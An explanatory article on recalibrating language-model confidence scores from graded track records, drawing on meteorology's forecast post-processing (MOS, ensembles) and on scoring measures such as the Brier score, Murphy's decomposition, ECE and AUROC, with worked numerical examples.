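# Recalibrating AI confidence from track records, as meteorology recalibrates forecast models

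## What it means to correct a forecast from its record

Weather services correct the raw output of their forecast models before publishing it as probabilities. They compare a record of the model's past predictions with the weather that followed, fit a statistical correction, and apply it to each new forecast. Meteorologists call this post-processing, or recalibration. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a key part of forecasting in many national weather services, with methods that range from simple bias corrections to neural networks.

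Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have a similar problem. A user can obtain an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right, but that estimate is often too high. To correct this, a forecaster would leave the model unchanged, grade a large batch of its past answers, and work out how often the answers at each estimated probability were right.

### What a weather model computes, and how it errs

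A numerical weather model is a computer program that predicts how the atmosphere will change. It stores the temperature, wind, pressure and moisture at each point on a grid covering the globe, then solves equations for fluid motion and heat transfer to calculate those values a short time later. It repeats this step to forecast up to about 15 days ahead. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has issued such forecasts since 1979. According to ECMWF's history of its modelling, the distance between grid points has shrunk from 208 km to 9 km, and the number of values describing the atmosphere at one moment has grown from under a million to 452 billion, across 137 vertical levels and 51 parallel runs.

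A thunderstorm's updraught still fits between grid points nine kilometres apart, so the model uses approximate formulas for the average effect of processes this small. These approximations are one of the two sources of error that ECMWF lists. The other is the starting state, because nobody measures the whole atmosphere and the service fills the gaps partly with output from the model itself.

Some of the resulting error is random, but an error in a formula recurs whenever the same conditions do. ECMWF's guide for forecasters describes a very hot spell in Cordoba in June 2017, when the model put the maximum temperature about 3 °C too low because its figures for the flow of heat and moisture between ground and air were wrong. A record can reveal recurring errors like this. *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (2013) reports that the average of an American set of forecasts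 differed from the observed temperature by an amount that varied with the seasons, so a forecaster could fit a seasonal curve to the difference and subtract it.

Forecasters also can't tell from a single run how far to trust it. In 1992 ECMWF and its American counterpart therefore began to run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same time made from slightly different starting states or model settings. ECMWF makes one control run and 50 others, slightly altering the starting state for each and randomly changing the model's approximate formulas during the run. If 40 of 50 runs predict rain at a given place on Thursday, the obvious estimate is an 80% chance of rain.

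That reading is usually too confident. The altered starting conditions and random changes represent only the uncertainties the designers knew how to include, and all the runs share one grid and one set of equations. *Rapid adjustment and post-processing of temperature forecast trajectories* (2019) reports that the spread does not cover every source of uncertainty and is on average too narrow.

Counting how often the observed value falls between an ensemble's lowest and highest runs tests whether the ensemble is too narrow. If the real weather behaved like one more member of a 20-member ensemble, the observed value would be equally likely to take any of 21 places in the ranking. It would lie between the lowest and highest runs in 19 of those places, or about 90% of the time. If the observations fall inside that range clearly less often, as they usually do, the ensemble is too narrow.

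Some ensembles have too wide a spread, though. ECMWF now also runs a machine-learning ensemble, which learned from past weather data and does not solve the physical equations. ECMWF lists as a known issue that this ensemble's spread is on average too wide for a range of variables.

*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) applied the same two correction methods to wind-speed forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based and machine-learned ensembles for July to November 2025. The raw physics-based forecasts were clearly better, but correction improved both sets and removed most of the difference between them. The study covers only one weather variable over five months, but it shows that this type of correction needs only the model's output and the observations, not any physics inside the model.

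### What a language model is, and what its confidence means

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To generate text, a program picks a token, adds it to the passage and runs the network again.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build such a model in stages. Pre-training on an immense body of text takes weeks or months and produces a base model. Post-training then aims to make the model follow instructions, reason and suit its users. It can include further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others based on human preference or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the result. Many recent models are also trained to write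 out intermediate steps before they answer.

"Confidence in an answer" can mean several different numbers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares some of the common ones. One is the probability that the model assigns to an answer's letter, such as C, as its next token on a multiple-choice question. Another is the probability it assigns to the word "true" when it is shown a question with an answer and asked whether the answer is correct. A third is the percentage the model gives when asked for its confidence. These numbers can differ for the same answer. Each is a form of *raw confidence*, the number a system gives, before any correction, for how likely its answer is to be right.

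Post-training tends to make a model's raw confidence less reliable even as it improves the answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested base and post-trained versions of six models on multiple-choice questions from 57 disciplines. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. For the smallest Gemma 3 model in the test, accuracy rose from 49% to 57% and the gap grew from 6 points to 38. These are openly available models of modest size, and outsiders mostly cannot repeat the comparison on the largest commercial systems. Still, the pattern is familiar enough that *BaseCal* (2026) and *SupportCal* (2026) both use the base model as a guide for correcting its post-trained version.

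### One set-up for both

A rain forecast and a chatbot's answer fit the same description. A system gives a score *s*. Later somebody finds out the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened or the answer was right, and 0 if not. The stored pairs of *s* and *y* make up the *record*. From the record a statistician fits a function *g*, the *correction*, so that

g(s) ≈ P(y = 1 | s),

which reads: *g(s)* estimates the probability that *y* is 1, given that the score was *s*.

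For rain, *s* might be the share of ensemble runs that have rain. The method also works for a quantity such as temperature if the forecaster sets a threshold, such as whether the day will be warmer than 30 °C. For a language model, *s* is one of the kinds of raw confidence above. Suppose the record holds 1,000 answers with a raw confidence of about 0.9, and 700 of them were right. Then *g*(0.9) is 0.7, and the user sees a confidence of 0.7 on the next answer with a raw confidence of 0.9. Weather services often use several model variables instead of a single score, as in model output statistics, their classic regression method, but the logic is the same.

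The correction changes only the confidence score, so a wrong answer stays wrong. *g* also can't distinguish between answers that share a score. If half of those 1,000 answers were sums, 95% of them right, and half were obscure dates, 45% of them right, then 0.7 is correct for the batch as a whole but 0.25 too low for the sums and 0.25 too high for the dates.

### Why calibration is not enough

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability come true. The base rate, which meteorologists call climatology, is the overall frequency of the event, or of correct answers.

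Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days, and a forecaster there says "30%" every morning regardless of conditions. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to hang out the washing, because it is the same every day. Suppose a colleague says 80% on a third of the days and 5% on the rest, and it rains on 80% and 5% of those days respectively. The colleague's forecasts are also calibrated and average 30%, but people can use them to plan.

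The colleague adds sharpness, which is how concentrated forecasts are. Sharp forecasts give probabilities near 0 or 1, or a narrow predicted range, whatever the outcomes. Sharpness alone is easy to achieve, since anyone can say 0% or 100% every day. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore proposed that forecasters make their forecasts as sharp as they can while staying calibrated.

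Their paper shows the danger in a simulation. On each of 10,000 occasions, a computer drew a number to stand for the current state of the atmosphere, then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on that number, with variance 1. An ideal forecaster saw the number and gave exactly that curve as the forecast. A climatological forecaster never saw the number and always gave the same wider curve, centred on zero with variance 2. A standard calibration check plots a histogram of where each outcome fell within the forecast curve, and a flat histogram counts as a pass. The histograms for both forecasters were essentially flat.

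The same thing can happen with a language model. If a model gets 80% of its questions right, a correction that assigns 80% confidence to every answer is calibrated on those questions but doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. Fitting *g* produces this same correction when the raw score carries no information about correctness, because the best fit is then a flat line at the base rate.

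### The question, and the conditions behind the weather case

A correction fitted from outside, on a record of graded answers, may give a language model's next answer a confidence figure that people can trust. In *BAS* (2026), a correction of this kind, applied to five models on a set of factual questions, typically cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 60–90 points to low single digits. But the base-rate forecaster would close that gap too, so the drop does not show how well the corrected numbers separate right answers from wrong ones. The paper also cautions that the practical benefit depends on how well the graded answers reflect actual use.

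In weather forecasting, the method rests on four conditions:

1. There are many similar forecasts. Kocsis and Baran had 9,246 stations and 153 days, or up to 1.4 million pairs of forecast and observation for each forecast range.
2. Outcomes arrive promptly and are objective. An instrument measures the wind at the hour in question, and the forecast has no influence on the reading. Even so, Kocsis and Baran started from 16,367 stations and dropped those with too many gaps.
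3. The model, and its relation to the weather, stay stable for long enough. The American weather service warns in NOAA's *What is MOS?* that a changed model means new equations and a new sample. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) adds that corrected forecasts can still be miscalibrated if the relationship between forecasts and observations shifts.
4. Somebody has stored the record. Lerch, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)*, could draw on more than 12 years of forecasts from the German Weather Service, matched to observations at 170 stations.

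Weather services have to work to maintain these conditions. ECMWF upgrades its main model roughly once a year, according to its *Forecaster User Guide*, and runs the current version on dates from the past 20 or 30 years to learn how that version behaves.

With language models, each condition is open to doubt. One user asks about a tax rule and the next about a bug in a program, and the two may not belong in the same record. Some answers take an expert an hour to grade, and experts may disagree. Developers also keep changing models after release, often by further fine-tuning, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. A record may therefore belong to a version that nobody uses any more.

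## Measuring whether stated probabilities can be trusted

One outcome cannot show whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been sound, because it allowed for 30 dry days in every 100. Forecasters therefore use several measures to judge probabilities across many forecasts. These measures can rank the same two forecasts differently, so a correction can appear to work by one measure and not by another.

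### Stated and observed frequencies

The simplest check is to group past forecasts by stated probability and count how often the event happened in each group. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, printed such a table for 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. It rained 7% of the time when the stated chance was below 20%, but only 50% of the time when it was 80% or more. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale, which is the idea behind recalibration.

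A reliability diagram plots the same information, with stated probability along the bottom and observed frequency up the side. Points for calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the event happened less often than the forecasts stated. A histogram under the diagram usually shows how many forecasts were made at each probability.

Take an invented batch of 1,000 answers from a language model, which states one of three levels of confidence:

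| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 450 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

All three points lie below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident at every level. Its confidence is still informative, because answers with higher confidence were right more often. In total, 620 answers were right, so the base rate is 0.62.

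Machine-learning researchers often reduce the diagram to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |f_b − c_b|

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n_b* the number in bin *b*, *f_b* the share of those answers that were right and *c_b* their average confidence. For the batch above, ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.23.

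### The Brier score, and why a score must be proper

The Brier score compares each probability with its own outcome and needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *s* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 or 0:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (s_i − y_i)²

A right answer stated at 0.95 adds only 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong answer at the same confidence adds 0.9025. The batch of 1,000 answers scores 0.2585. Lower is better, and anyone who says 50% every time scores exactly 0.25, so this model's raw confidence is slightly worse than a permanent shrug. (Brier's own formula added up the squared differences for "rain" and for "no rain", so scores in some older papers are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.)

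Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "hedging" or "playing the system". Squaring the difference achieves this, and the plain difference does not. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, show why with the linear score, which averages |s − y|. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is *q* and states *s*. The expected linear score is

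q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s = q + s(1 − 2q).

This is a straight line in *s*, so its lowest point is always at one end. With a belief of 70%, the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.42, but a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.30. Forecasters who want a good linear score should therefore round every belief to 0 or 1. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q),

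which is lowest when *s* equals *q*. For the same belief of 70%, honesty now scores 0.21 and a claim of certainty 0.30.

A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if any other statement does worse. A score must also be proper when a statistician fits a correction by minimising it on the track record. The linear score is improper, and minimising it would push every probability to 0 or 1, however good the data.

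The logarithmic score, or log loss, is also strictly proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log loss = −(1/N) Σ [y_i ln s_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − s_i)]

The two scores differ most in how heavily they penalize confident errors. A wrong answer at 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and one at 0.9999 adds almost 1, so the Brier score hardly distinguishes them. The log loss for those errors is 4.6 and 9.2, and for an error at full certainty it is infinite. In practice, researchers move stated probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1 before computing the log loss, and the size of that adjustment sets the penalty for the worst errors. In the batch above, the log loss is 0.799, and the 150 wrong answers at 0.95 account for more than half of it.

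### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, which show what is wrong with a forecast in a way that a single score, such as 0.2585, does not.

Suppose a forecaster uses only a limited set of probabilities. Let *s_k* be one of them, *w_k* the share of forecasts that state it, *f_k* the observed frequency in that group, and *b* the base rate. Within the group, a share *f_k* of the outcomes are 1 and the rest are 0, so the group's Brier score is

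f_k(1 − s_k)² + (1 − f_k)s_k² = (s_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k).

The last term is the variance of the outcomes within the group. Because the group frequencies average out to *b*, the weighted average of these variances is

Σ w_k f_k(1 − f_k) = b(1 − b) − Σ w_k(f_k − b)².

Averaging the group scores therefore gives

Brier = Σ w_k(s_k − f_k)² − Σ w_k(f_k − b)² + b(1 − b),

or

Brier = reliability term − resolution + uncertainty.

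The reliability term is the average squared distance from the diagonal of the reliability diagram, so a smaller value is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much the groups' observed frequencies differ from the base rate, and a larger value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and outcomes, and is greatest when half the answers are right.

For the 1,000 answers:

- reliability term: 0.6 × 0.20² + 0.3 × 0.25² + 0.1 × 0.35² = 0.055
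- resolution: 0.6 × 0.13² + 0.3 × 0.12² + 0.1 × 0.42² = 0.0321
- uncertainty: 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356

The sum 0.055 − 0.0321 + 0.2356 gives 0.2585 again. A perfect correction would replace 0.95 with 0.75, 0.75 with 0.50 and 0.55 with 0.20, which would remove the reliability term and lower the Brier score to 0.2035. A forecaster who stated 0.62 for every answer would have zero reliability and resolution terms, and would score 0.2356.

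Siegert points out in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the decomposition needs only the scores of the raw, corrected and base-rate forecasts. Reliability is the raw score minus the corrected score, resolution is the base-rate score minus the corrected score, and uncertainty is the base-rate score. The same subtractions work for other scores. With log loss, the raw, corrected and base-rate forecasts score 0.799, 0.595 and 0.664, so reliability is 0.204 and resolution is 0.069.

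The corrected score of 0.2035 is a best case, because the correction and the test use the same 1,000 outcomes. A correction fitted on old answers and applied to new ones would usually do somewhat worse.

The decomposition also sets a limit on what a correction of a single number can do. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove for every proper score that such a correction can reduce only the reliability term. They split off a further part, the grouping loss, which arises when one confidence score covers cases with different true chances. Take the earlier batch of 1,000 answers at 0.9, half of them sums (95% right) and half obscure dates (45% right). Its Brier score is 0.25:

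- 0.04 comes from stating 0.9 when 70% were right, and a correction removes it.
- 0.0625 comes from treating sums and dates alike, which is the grouping loss.
- 0.1475 comes from outcomes that remain uncertain even when the type of question is known.

A forecaster can reduce the grouping loss only by using information beyond the score. Weather services often do this. For example, Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen report in *Reforecasts* that a correction based on whole rainfall patterns improved American forecasts, mainly by increasing their resolution.

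### Skill against a reference forecast

Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. If a model gets 95% of an easy test right, uncertainty is only 0.0475, and a Brier score of 0.06 is worse than stating the base rate each time. On a test where the model gets half the questions right, a score of 0.20 is an improvement on the base rate. Meteorologists therefore often report the Brier skill score,

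BSS = 1 − Brier / Brier_ref,

where Brier_ref is the score of a simple reference forecast. A perfect forecast gets 1, a forecast no better than the reference gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative value. Against the base rate, the raw confidence in the 1,000-answer example has a skill of −0.10 and the corrected confidence 0.14.

The skill score is no longer strictly proper if the analyst takes the base rate from the same sample as the forecasts, though the benefit from hedging shrinks as the sample grows. Gneiting and Raftery (*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, 2005) and Jolliffe and Stephenson both correct a 2004 claim to the contrary. Jolliffe and Stephenson also prove that no proper score of the usual averaged kind can give all unskilled forecasts the same value. A forecast can therefore look skilful compared with random guesses but unskilful compared with the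 base rate.

The reference also has to be fair. Siegert examined forecasts of average European summer temperature for 1983 to 2009, a period with a clear warming trend. When the reference was the spread of all past summers, the resolution of the forecasts was 0.079 °C. With a reference that took the previous summer into account, it fell to 0.043 °C, so almost half of the apparent resolution had come from using a reference that was easy to beat.

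### Scoring a whole range of values

Those temperature figures come from another score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which meteorologists use when the forecast covers a quantity such as temperature or wind speed. The forecast is then a curve *F(x)*, the probability that the value will be *x* or less. For every possible threshold *x*, the forecast implies a probability for a yes-or-no event, and the CRPS adds up the squared errors over all thresholds:

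CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The second term is 1 for thresholds at or above the observed value *y* and 0 below it. An equivalent form is easier to apply to an ensemble:

CRPS = (average distance from members to observation) − ½ × (average distance between members)

The second average covers all ordered pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. Suppose three members predict 18, 20 and 22 °C and the thermometer shows 21 °C. Their errors are 3, 1 and 1 °C, which average 1.67 °C. The average distance between members is 1.78 °C, and half of that is 0.89 °C. The CRPS is therefore 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78 °C.

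The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) has the same unit as the forecast. For a forecast of a single value it equals the absolute error, so a forecast of 20 °C that is off by 1 °C scores 1 °C. This lets a weather service compare an ensemble directly with a single run. CRPS is less useful for language models, because their answers are usually either right or wrong.

### The faults of expected calibration error

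Unlike the scores above, ECE is not proper. The forecaster who states 0.62 for all 1,000 answers and the perfect correction with its three levels both have an ECE of 0, although the correction has the better Brier score. A developer who chose between them by ECE alone would have no reason to prefer the useful one.

ECE also depends on where the bin boundaries fall. Suppose 500 answers have a confidence of 0.81 and are right 95% of the time, while another 500 have a confidence of 0.89 and are right 75% of the time. In a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so ECE is 0. With a boundary at 0.85, ECE is 0.14. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. In the paper's test of a recalibrated image classifier, the error seemed to be about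 0.02 with the customary 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large.

With limited data, narrow bins cause the opposite problem. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers with a confidence of 0.8, 16 will be right on average, but the number varies by chance, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy is about 7 percentage points. ECE counts gaps in either direction as error, so these chance gaps do not cancel out across bins. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model many times and found that its ECE was consistently well above zero. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, which are what a good correction should produce.

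This bias can lead a developer to choose the wrong correction method. Roelofs and colleagues compared three correction methods on each of ten image classifiers. Choosing the best method by ECE gave the same result as choosing by their most careful estimate of the true error for only three of the ten classifiers.

Estimates improve with equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers. Equal-width bins work badly when most answers have a confidence above 0.9, because nearly all of them land in the last bin and few are left for the others. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with equal-mass bins for every binned estimate they tried. Their own method uses as many equal-mass bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next, and it selected the right correction in seven of the ten cases. Equal-mass bins are harder to form when a model states the same round number,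 such as 95%, for hundreds of answers.

Another remedy, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology, estimates how much of each squared gap is due to chance and subtracts it:

(f_b − c_b)² − f_b(1 − f_b)/(n_b − 1)

If 14 of 20 answers at a confidence of 0.8 are right, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.010, and the part expected by chance is 0.011. The debiased value is slightly below zero, so a ten-point gap in a bin this small is no evidence of miscalibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends debiased estimates for testing whether a model is calibrated, because tests using the plain estimate reject well-calibrated models too often. Neither remedy makes the measure proper, since a constant forecast at the base rate still passes.

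### Reliability diagrams without chosen bins

Reliability diagrams can also change greatly with the number of bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020; journal version 2021) plotted corrected rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from one rainy season. The same forecasts produced three very different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins.

Their alternative, isotonic regression, lets the data set the bins, assuming only that the observed frequency should not fall as the stated probability rises. It sorts the forecasts by stated probability. Wherever the observed frequency drops from one group to the next, it merges the two groups and replaces their frequencies with the joint average, repeating this until no drop remains. If five forecasts in rising order have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, there is a drop between the second and third, and merging them gives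 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

The resulting curve shows how reliable the forecasts are and also supplies corrected probabilities. For ECMWF's raw ensemble at Niamey, the method assigned a rain probability of 12.5% when 9 to 20 of the 52 runs had rain, and 48.1% when 21 to 42 did. These long flat stretches show that the exact number of rainy runs within each range was of little use for predicting rain.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also use the curve to split the Brier score. If the observed frequencies already rise with the stated ones, as in the 1,000-answer example, their three parts are the same as Murphy's. They obtained these values for Niamey:

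| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ECMWF ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| The same ensemble, corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Statistical forecast from past observations | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

In 86 forecasts of rain over northern tropical Africa, the raw output of one of the world's best weather models was worse than a forecast of the base rate. Correction removed most of the miscalibration and made the forecast better than the base rate, but still worse than a purely statistical forecast with more resolution. The sample is small, and Dimitriadis and colleagues describe rain in this region as particularly hard to predict.

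A small sample also makes any curve stray from the diagonal, so the method draws a consistency band around the diagonal. The band shows how far the curve would stray by chance if the forecasts were calibrated. It assumes that the cases are independent, which is often untrue of rain on successive days or of 20 questions about the same document.

### Ranking without calibration

Some uses of confidence require only a ranking. An editor with time to check 50 answers wants the 50 most doubtful, whatever their exact probabilities. The usual measure of ranking quality is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than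 chance.

The 1,000 answers form 620 × 380 = 235,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 115,500 pairs, and the two tie in 91,600. With each tie counted as half, AUROC is (115,500 + 45,800) / 235,600, or 0.68.

AUROC is still 0.68 after the perfect correction because the three levels keep their order. Afrin and Shihab (2026) state the general rule in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that no strictly increasing correction changes AUROC. A high AUROC therefore does not show that the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. For example, a model that stated 0.99 for every right answer and 0.98 for every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC of 1.

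A related measure, the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), is common in work on models that may decline to answer. It is the average error rate among accepted answers as a user accepts a growing share of them, starting with the most confident. It too depends only on the order of the confidence scores, together with the model's accuracy.

### What miscalibration costs a user

A simple decision rule connects these scores to money. Suppose someone can pay a cost *C* to protect against an event that would otherwise cause a loss *L*. If the event has probability *p*, going unprotected costs *pL* on average. Protection pays when *pL* is greater than *C*, so the rule is to act when

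p > C / L.

For a language model, the event is a wrong answer and the protection is a check by a person. Suppose a check costs €3 and always finds the error, while a missed error costs €10. Checking an answer then saves money on average if its chance of being wrong exceeds 0.3. In the batch of 1,000, the raw confidence implies error chances of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.45, but the true frequencies are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.80.

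| Confidence the user relies on | Answers checked | Checks | Missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 100 | €300 | €3,000 | €3,300 |
| Always 0.62 | 1,000 | €3,000 | €0 | €3,000 |
| Corrected | 400 | €1,200 | €1,500 | €2,700 |

Trusting the raw confidence costs €600 more than trusting the corrected one. The difference comes entirely from the 300 answers with a raw confidence of 0.75. Half of them are wrong, but that confidence is just high enough for the user to skip the check. Checking every answer would cost less than trusting the raw confidence.

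Miscalibration harms users only when their threshold for checking an answer lies between the stated probability and the true one. If a missed error cost €300, for example, the threshold would be 0.01, and users would lose nothing because they would check every answer with or without a correction.

The Brier score averages over all such users. Set *L* to 1, so that the threshold is *C*, and compare each decision with that of someone who knows the outcome in advance. Let *p* be the stated chance of the event, and let *y* be 1 if it happens. A user whose threshold lies below *p* protects, and wastes *C* if the event does not happen. A user whose threshold lies above *p* does not protect, and loses 1 − *C* if it does. Over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the average excess cost is

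(1 − y)p²/2 + y(1 − p)²/2 = (p − y)²/2,

which is half the Brier score. For the 1,000 answers, that is 12.9 cents per answer for each euro at stake with the raw confidence, and 10.2 cents with the corrected one.

Gneiting and Raftery describe the Brier score as weighting all cost-loss ratios equally, and show that the log score puts much more weight on ratios near 0 and 1. The Brier score therefore suits a developer who knows nothing about the users. A hospital that must act on a 1% chance of error needs good probabilities near 0 and 1, so it learns more from the log score or from the costs at its own threshold.

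### The measures in recent studies of language models

Work on language models still relies heavily on ECE. *BAS* reports ECE and AURC alongside a new score, which it proposes because both older measures can miss rare errors at very high confidence. A gap between confidence and accuracy, such as the one Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured, also does not show how much resolution the confidence has, and therefore how useful a correction would be.

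Some newer studies use proper scores as their main measures. Afrin and Shihab tested corrections for language models that judge other models' answers. Their primary measures were the Brier score and log loss, with equal-mass ECE and AUROC secondary, so that a constant forecast could not look strong just by matching the base rate. They also cite ConfidenceBench, a 2026 benchmark that applies proper scores to the percentages that leading models state.

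When Afrin and Shihab applied the judges' raw confidence to each new type of task, the Brier score averaged 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by always saying 50%. Their ECE values are noisy because each test had only 24 answers, six in each of four bins. With six answers at a confidence of 0.8, a perfectly calibrated judge would show an average gap of 13 percentage points between confidence and accuracy by chance, so Afrin and Shihab interpret their ECE values only in aggregate.

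Like ECE, proper scores average over all the questions in a test, so a good overall score can hide opposite errors on different kinds of question. Finding these errors requires scoring each kind separately, which leaves fewer answers for each estimate. The scores also depend on accurate grading. If a grader marks one answer in ten wrongly, even a model that assigned 100% to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one would appear overconfident.

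## How weather services built corrections from stored forecasts

The US National Weather Service has included a probability of precipitation in its public forecasts nationwide since 1965 (Murphy and Winkler, 1973, *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*). At first, the forecasters on duty chose the number themselves. They could consult a computer model, but a single run predicted only rain or no rain. The models of the 1960s also gave poor temperatures near the ground or none at all, and their surface winds did not account for local hills (Dallavalle, *The Early Years*). Forecasters had to judge what the model's large-scale pressure and humidity meant for a particular town.

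In 1969 the service began issuing computer-generated probabilities based on a record of past model output. It already used another statistical method for temperature, and that method's main weakness explains why the service needed the record.

### Perfect prog

William Klein, who became director of the service's Techniques Development Laboratory in the mid-1960s, used observations alone to fit equations relating the weather at a station to the state of the upper air at about the same time. To make a forecast, Klein's team put the model's predicted upper-air values into the equations as if they were observations. Meteorologists call this method "perfect prog" because it treats the prognosis as perfect.

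Glahn's *Operational NWP Postprocessing* describes how Klein had run into the problem with this assumption in a 1948 study of winter rain in the Tennessee Valley. Klein's method picked the right rainfall category about two-thirds of the time when it used observed upper-air maps, but only about a quarter of the time when it used maps that forecasters had drawn in advance. With the forecast maps, it also did worse than an official forecaster.

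An invented example shows what happens to a probability. Suppose it rains on 80% of the days when the air over a town is humid, and on 10% of the days when it is dry. A perfect prog equation gives an 80% chance of rain whenever the model predicts humid air. But if the air turns out humid on only 70% of those days, the real chance is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59.

For forecasts further ahead, the model might be right about humid air only half the time. The chance of rain is then 45%, but perfect prog still gives 80%.

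The method still had practical advantages. Klein's temperature equations, which went into service in 1968 for 131 stations, drew on 18 years of observations, far more than anyone had of model output. The same equations could be used for every lead time and remained usable when the model changed. By March 1970 their forecasts were close enough to the national centre's manual forecasts that the service stopped making the manual ones.

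### Fitting to the model's own forecasts

Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry, two meteorologists at the same laboratory, proposed in 1968 to relate the observed weather to what the model had predicted for that time. In the example above, they would collect the past days on which the model predicted humid air and count how often it rained, which gives 59% directly. They would fit separate equations for each lead time, so the longer-range forecast would get its own figure of 45%. If the model is always too dry, the record contains many rainy days with low predicted humidity, and the fitted equation allows for that. Glahn and Lowry named the method model output statistics (MOS) in 1969 and described it in full in a 1972 paper.

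MOS can correct only errors that show up as a regular relationship between its predictors and the weather. NOAA lists several things MOS misses, including unusual climatic conditions and model errors that occur only in particular weather patterns.

MOS also needs a long run of forecasts from one model. According to Glahn, it couldn't be used in the early 1960s because models were changing quickly and managers had no interest in saving model output. In their 1972 paper, Glahn and Lowry called samples of model output "a perishable commodity", since each new model made the old samples less useful.

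The two methods competed inside the laboratory until August 1973. MOS then replaced perfect prog for maximum and minimum temperature, after tests had shown that MOS was more accurate. Klein came to support MOS. The service kept the older equations as a stopgap for when it had no suitable MOS forecast, such as after it introduced a new model.

### The record and the event

The laboratory began archiving the national model's output in October 1969. Dallavalle reports in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service* that each magnetic tape held between 40 and 140 megabytes, and that a job fitting equations for many stations could take a week to come back.

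The observations needed more care than the model output. Some stations reported rain without the amount, and others sent physically implausible readings or misused the reporting codes. The national climate archive checked the data before sending it, and the laboratory checked it again, partly by program and partly by eye. While testing the rain equations, Lowry and Glahn noticed that the model's forecasts for one year were unusually dry, and they left that year out of the record. The national centre's staff later traced the problem to a change in the model.

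For rain, the outcome was 1 if a station received at least 0.01 inch of precipitation (about a quarter of a millimetre, with snow measured as water) in a 12-hour period, and 0 otherwise. The periods ended 24, 36, 48 and 60 hours after the model run started. Observations came from 234 stations.

Each part of this definition affects the probability. In later American observations from 2008–09, measurable precipitation fell in 23% of 12-hour daytime periods but on 33% of whole days. If a forecaster meant the daytime period and a reader assumed the whole day, their probabilities would differ by ten percentage points on average, even if both were perfectly calibrated.

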